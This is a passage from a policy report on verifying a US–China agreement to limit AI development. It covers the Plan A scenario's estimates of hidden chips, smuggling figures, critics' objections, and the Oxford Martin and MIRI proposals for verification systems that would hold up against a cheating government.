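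For reasons like these, Harack and colleagues think that verification based on people is too insecure and unreliable to support an agreement by itself. They still think it is useful, because governments could set it up comparatively quickly and run it alongside technical checks. This seems right, since inspectors could make a large violation at a declared lab very risky but can't establish that no other lab exists.

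### How much could a state hide?

The most detailed public estimate comes from Plan A, a scenario that forecasters published in July 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends it. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and to move nearly all AI chips into datacenters that both can audit.

According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write the scenario, the forecasters think the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and a few factories make them, so governments could license every new sale and send auditors to the factories. Most older chips are in enormous datacenters that are hard to hide. Customer records from firms such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to most of the rest.

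The forecasters then estimated how much of the world's AI computing power China could obtain outside this system without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. They assumed that the United States carried out the plan competently and that China ran a competent effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* and the discussion below it report that the forecasters saw an 80% chance that the figure would be between 0.1% and 1.4%.

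The scenario assumes that the world will have computing power equal to about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, so the interval is equivalent to 200,000 to 2.8 million H100s. The median estimate is about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that the United States detects the project. At the earlier figure of 7 megawatts per 5,000 H100s, that many chips would need about 2.1 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Newer chips would need less power for the same computing, and if the chips were spread over 300 sites, each site would look ordinary.

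The model behind these figures depends on many judgments. The forecasters say they remain substantially uncertain and that members of their team had different intuitions about covert projects. Two features of the estimate also make it easy to misread.

One is the phrase "unambiguous evidence". The United States might have strong suspicions well before it had proof, and those suspicions could be enough to demand an inspection but perhaps not to end the deal.

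The interval also describes a share of the world's computing power, not of China's. Astral Codex Ten writes that the United States could be confident of auditing at least 98.5% of China's chips, but the interval doesn't support this. If China had a tenth of the world's computing power, hiding 1.4% of the world's total would mean hiding 14% of its own.

#### The uncertain starting total

The estimate also depends on knowing roughly how many chips China has at the start. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself.

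These figures imply that China had between 1.5 million and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, so auditors arriving at the end of 2025 would have known the total only to within a factor of about two. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites the variability of the estimates as a reason to require cloud companies to identify their customers. Public information can't settle the total either. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected public data on more than 500 large systems worldwide and estimates that they represent only 10–20% of total capacity.

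The smuggled chips matter less as the world's total number of chips grows. If China declared none of them and they all still worked in 2029, they would make up between 0.15% and 0.8% of the scenario's world total. That range fits within Plan A's interval but leaves little room for newly diverted chips at the optimistic end. An estimate as low as 0.1% therefore depends on investigators finding many of the smuggled chips or China declaring them.

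Ordinary devices are a smaller worry. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on them would take 5–10% of the world's phones and personal computers, more than any government could organize in secret.

#### What the hidden chips could do

The forecasters calculate that a project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems. Their rule of thumb is that a tenfold cut in computing power makes this process six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

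In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has 500,000 H100-equivalents and open AI research has about 100 million, a 200-fold difference. If the rule held over a gap that large, the hidden project would be about 60 times slower, so a process that took three months in the open would take about 15 years. At the low end of the interval, 3.5, it would take only four and a half years. A new method that needed far fewer chips would invalidate the calculation. One reply to this worry, in comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, is that such leaps have been rare.

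#### What critics say

Critics mostly accept the arithmetic but dispute the conditions it assumes. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the known chips may be more dangerous than the hidden ones. Under Plan A, more and more companies and countries would build up the chips and software needed for an intelligence explosion. If one of them secretly set off such an explosion, it could have superintelligence within a week. Finding a forbidden job in 14 days is a reasonable target for a company audit, but it would be too slow in this case.

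In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman disputes the claim that the system would work without trust, because each side would still have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. He also points out that Plan A needs declarations and new equipment covering about 99% of the world's AI computing power within roughly three years, although, according to the project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. The forecasters themselves estimate about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

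Another critic asks what would happen after an inspector found something worrying. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes a passage in which the two countries disagree about a new training method and their presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other. The critic argues that governments wouldn't accept such intrusive monitoring without an agreed procedure for settling disputes. One of the forecasters replied that mutual transparency would be an improvement even without such a procedure, and invited better proposals.

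This last objection applies to any audit between states. A domestic auditor can report a discrepancy to a regulator, which can impose a fine. No regulator has authority over both the United States and China, so even perfect evidence would only start a negotiation.

### What a state-proof system would need

Two long reports estimate what it would take to withstand a well-resourced government that is trying to cheat. Harack and colleagues wrote one for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Scher and Thiergart wrote the other at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

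The Oxford report also assumes, pessimistically, that developers can train large models across many small datacenters with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms quickly get more from each chip. The report describes two systems that might still work. Both produce a cryptographic commitment, such as a hash, for every computation the rules cover. One relies on the confidential computing features in existing chips, and the other on new devices in the network.

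In both systems, the owner later takes the real data to a neutral datacenter, which the two sides build and guard together. Like Cankaya's checking cluster, this datacenter compares the data with the commitment and releases only a verdict, which here is whether the work obeyed the rules. Inspectors must also examine all the hardware involved and keep watching it for tampering.

MIRI's report arrives at a similar list in a different way. It calls for computing facilities that both sides trust, close tracking of chips and their supply chain, and much better protection for model weights. It also describes one version of FlexHEG, the design that pairs each AI chip with a secure processor, as especially promising.

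| | Oxford Martin report | MIRI report |
|---|---|---|
| Available at once | Very little for rules on datacenter computing | Physical inspections and chip counts |
| Quickest new hardware | Network devices, perhaps in several months of focused work | One version of the secure processor, designed and tested in under two years, then fitted to existing chips |
| Full system | Probably feasible after about five years of serious effort | Most methods need years of research |
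| Role of people | Useful in parallel, but not strong enough alone | Inspections can often replace missing technology |

The reports disagree less than the first row suggests. MIRI's inspectors could immediately count chips and install cameras, but they couldn't show what the chips were computing, a problem the Oxford report says nobody can yet solve. Both reports also depend on political will. If governments began a serious effort in December 2026, a working system would be ready around the end of 2031, based on the Oxford estimate.

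Plan A is more optimistic. Astral Codex Ten says the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. The longer estimates look safer for planning, given the delays Friedman cites.

### Starting with companies and adding states later

Governments can start auditing companies before the full system is ready, and some of what they install now would still be useful in an agreement between states. The table sorts the main items by judgment, based on the designs above.

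| Installed for company audits | Value against a state | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories and transfer records | High | Both sides need proof that nobody rewrote them |
| Logs of batch sizes and software versions | High | Little |
| Optical splitters on network cables | High | Both sides inspect them again |
| Recorders attached to the splitters | Low | Replace with simple devices that each side can check |
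| Checking cluster owned by one regulator | Medium | Keep the fast chips, but add each side's own security devices |
| Seals and cameras | Medium | Replace with jointly chosen models and never rely on them alone |
| Attestation | Low | Keep as supporting evidence |
| Power meters | Low to medium | Replace with jointly built ones |

Several of these ratings follow from Cankaya's design. It uses seals and signing keys only as extra layers of defense. It also separates the powerful machines that repeat a job from the small devices that hash data, compare results and control what leaves the room. Only the small devices have to be completely trustworthy, so a regulator could reuse its expensive AI chips and replace the cheap parts around them.

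A system that measured only totals would be harder to upgrade. Cankaya expects checking a model's total training computation, or the split between training and inference, won't be enough for an agreement between rivals. Regulators who expect to need the state track later should therefore start keeping detailed records of individual jobs, even if today's rules require only totals.

Old inventories may be the most valuable item because nobody can create them afterward. Plan A's estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. If auditors had already been recording every chip for three years, chips that vanished during that year would leave a gap in the records. To make the records convincing to a rival, auditors could publish a hash of each day's inventory. The rival could later use it to confirm that nobody had altered the list, but not that the list was accurate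 when the auditors made it.

Several proposals would help with the transition. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that government and industry form a consortium to develop verification technology, shared hardware testbeds and one fully verifiable datacenter. Friedman would begin the international part with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Plan A, argues in a comment collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) that a poorly executed version of the plan could develop into a better one.

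MIRI's report lists verification against weaker, domestic opponents as a priority for further research, which also supports starting with companies. But a government might cite its company audits as proof that it is complying with an international agreement. A rival would be right to reject them, because that government would have chosen the auditors, the equipment and the sites.

Auditors also need to notice when a government may be backing the company. A supplier might stop answering their questions, engineers might receive secrecy orders, or the company might move chips to a building it can't discuss. Any of these could have an innocent explanation, such as an ordinary defense contract. Until someone confirms such an explanation, the auditors should withdraw conclusions that depend on supplier records, attestation or interviews, and certify only what they have counted and measured themselves.
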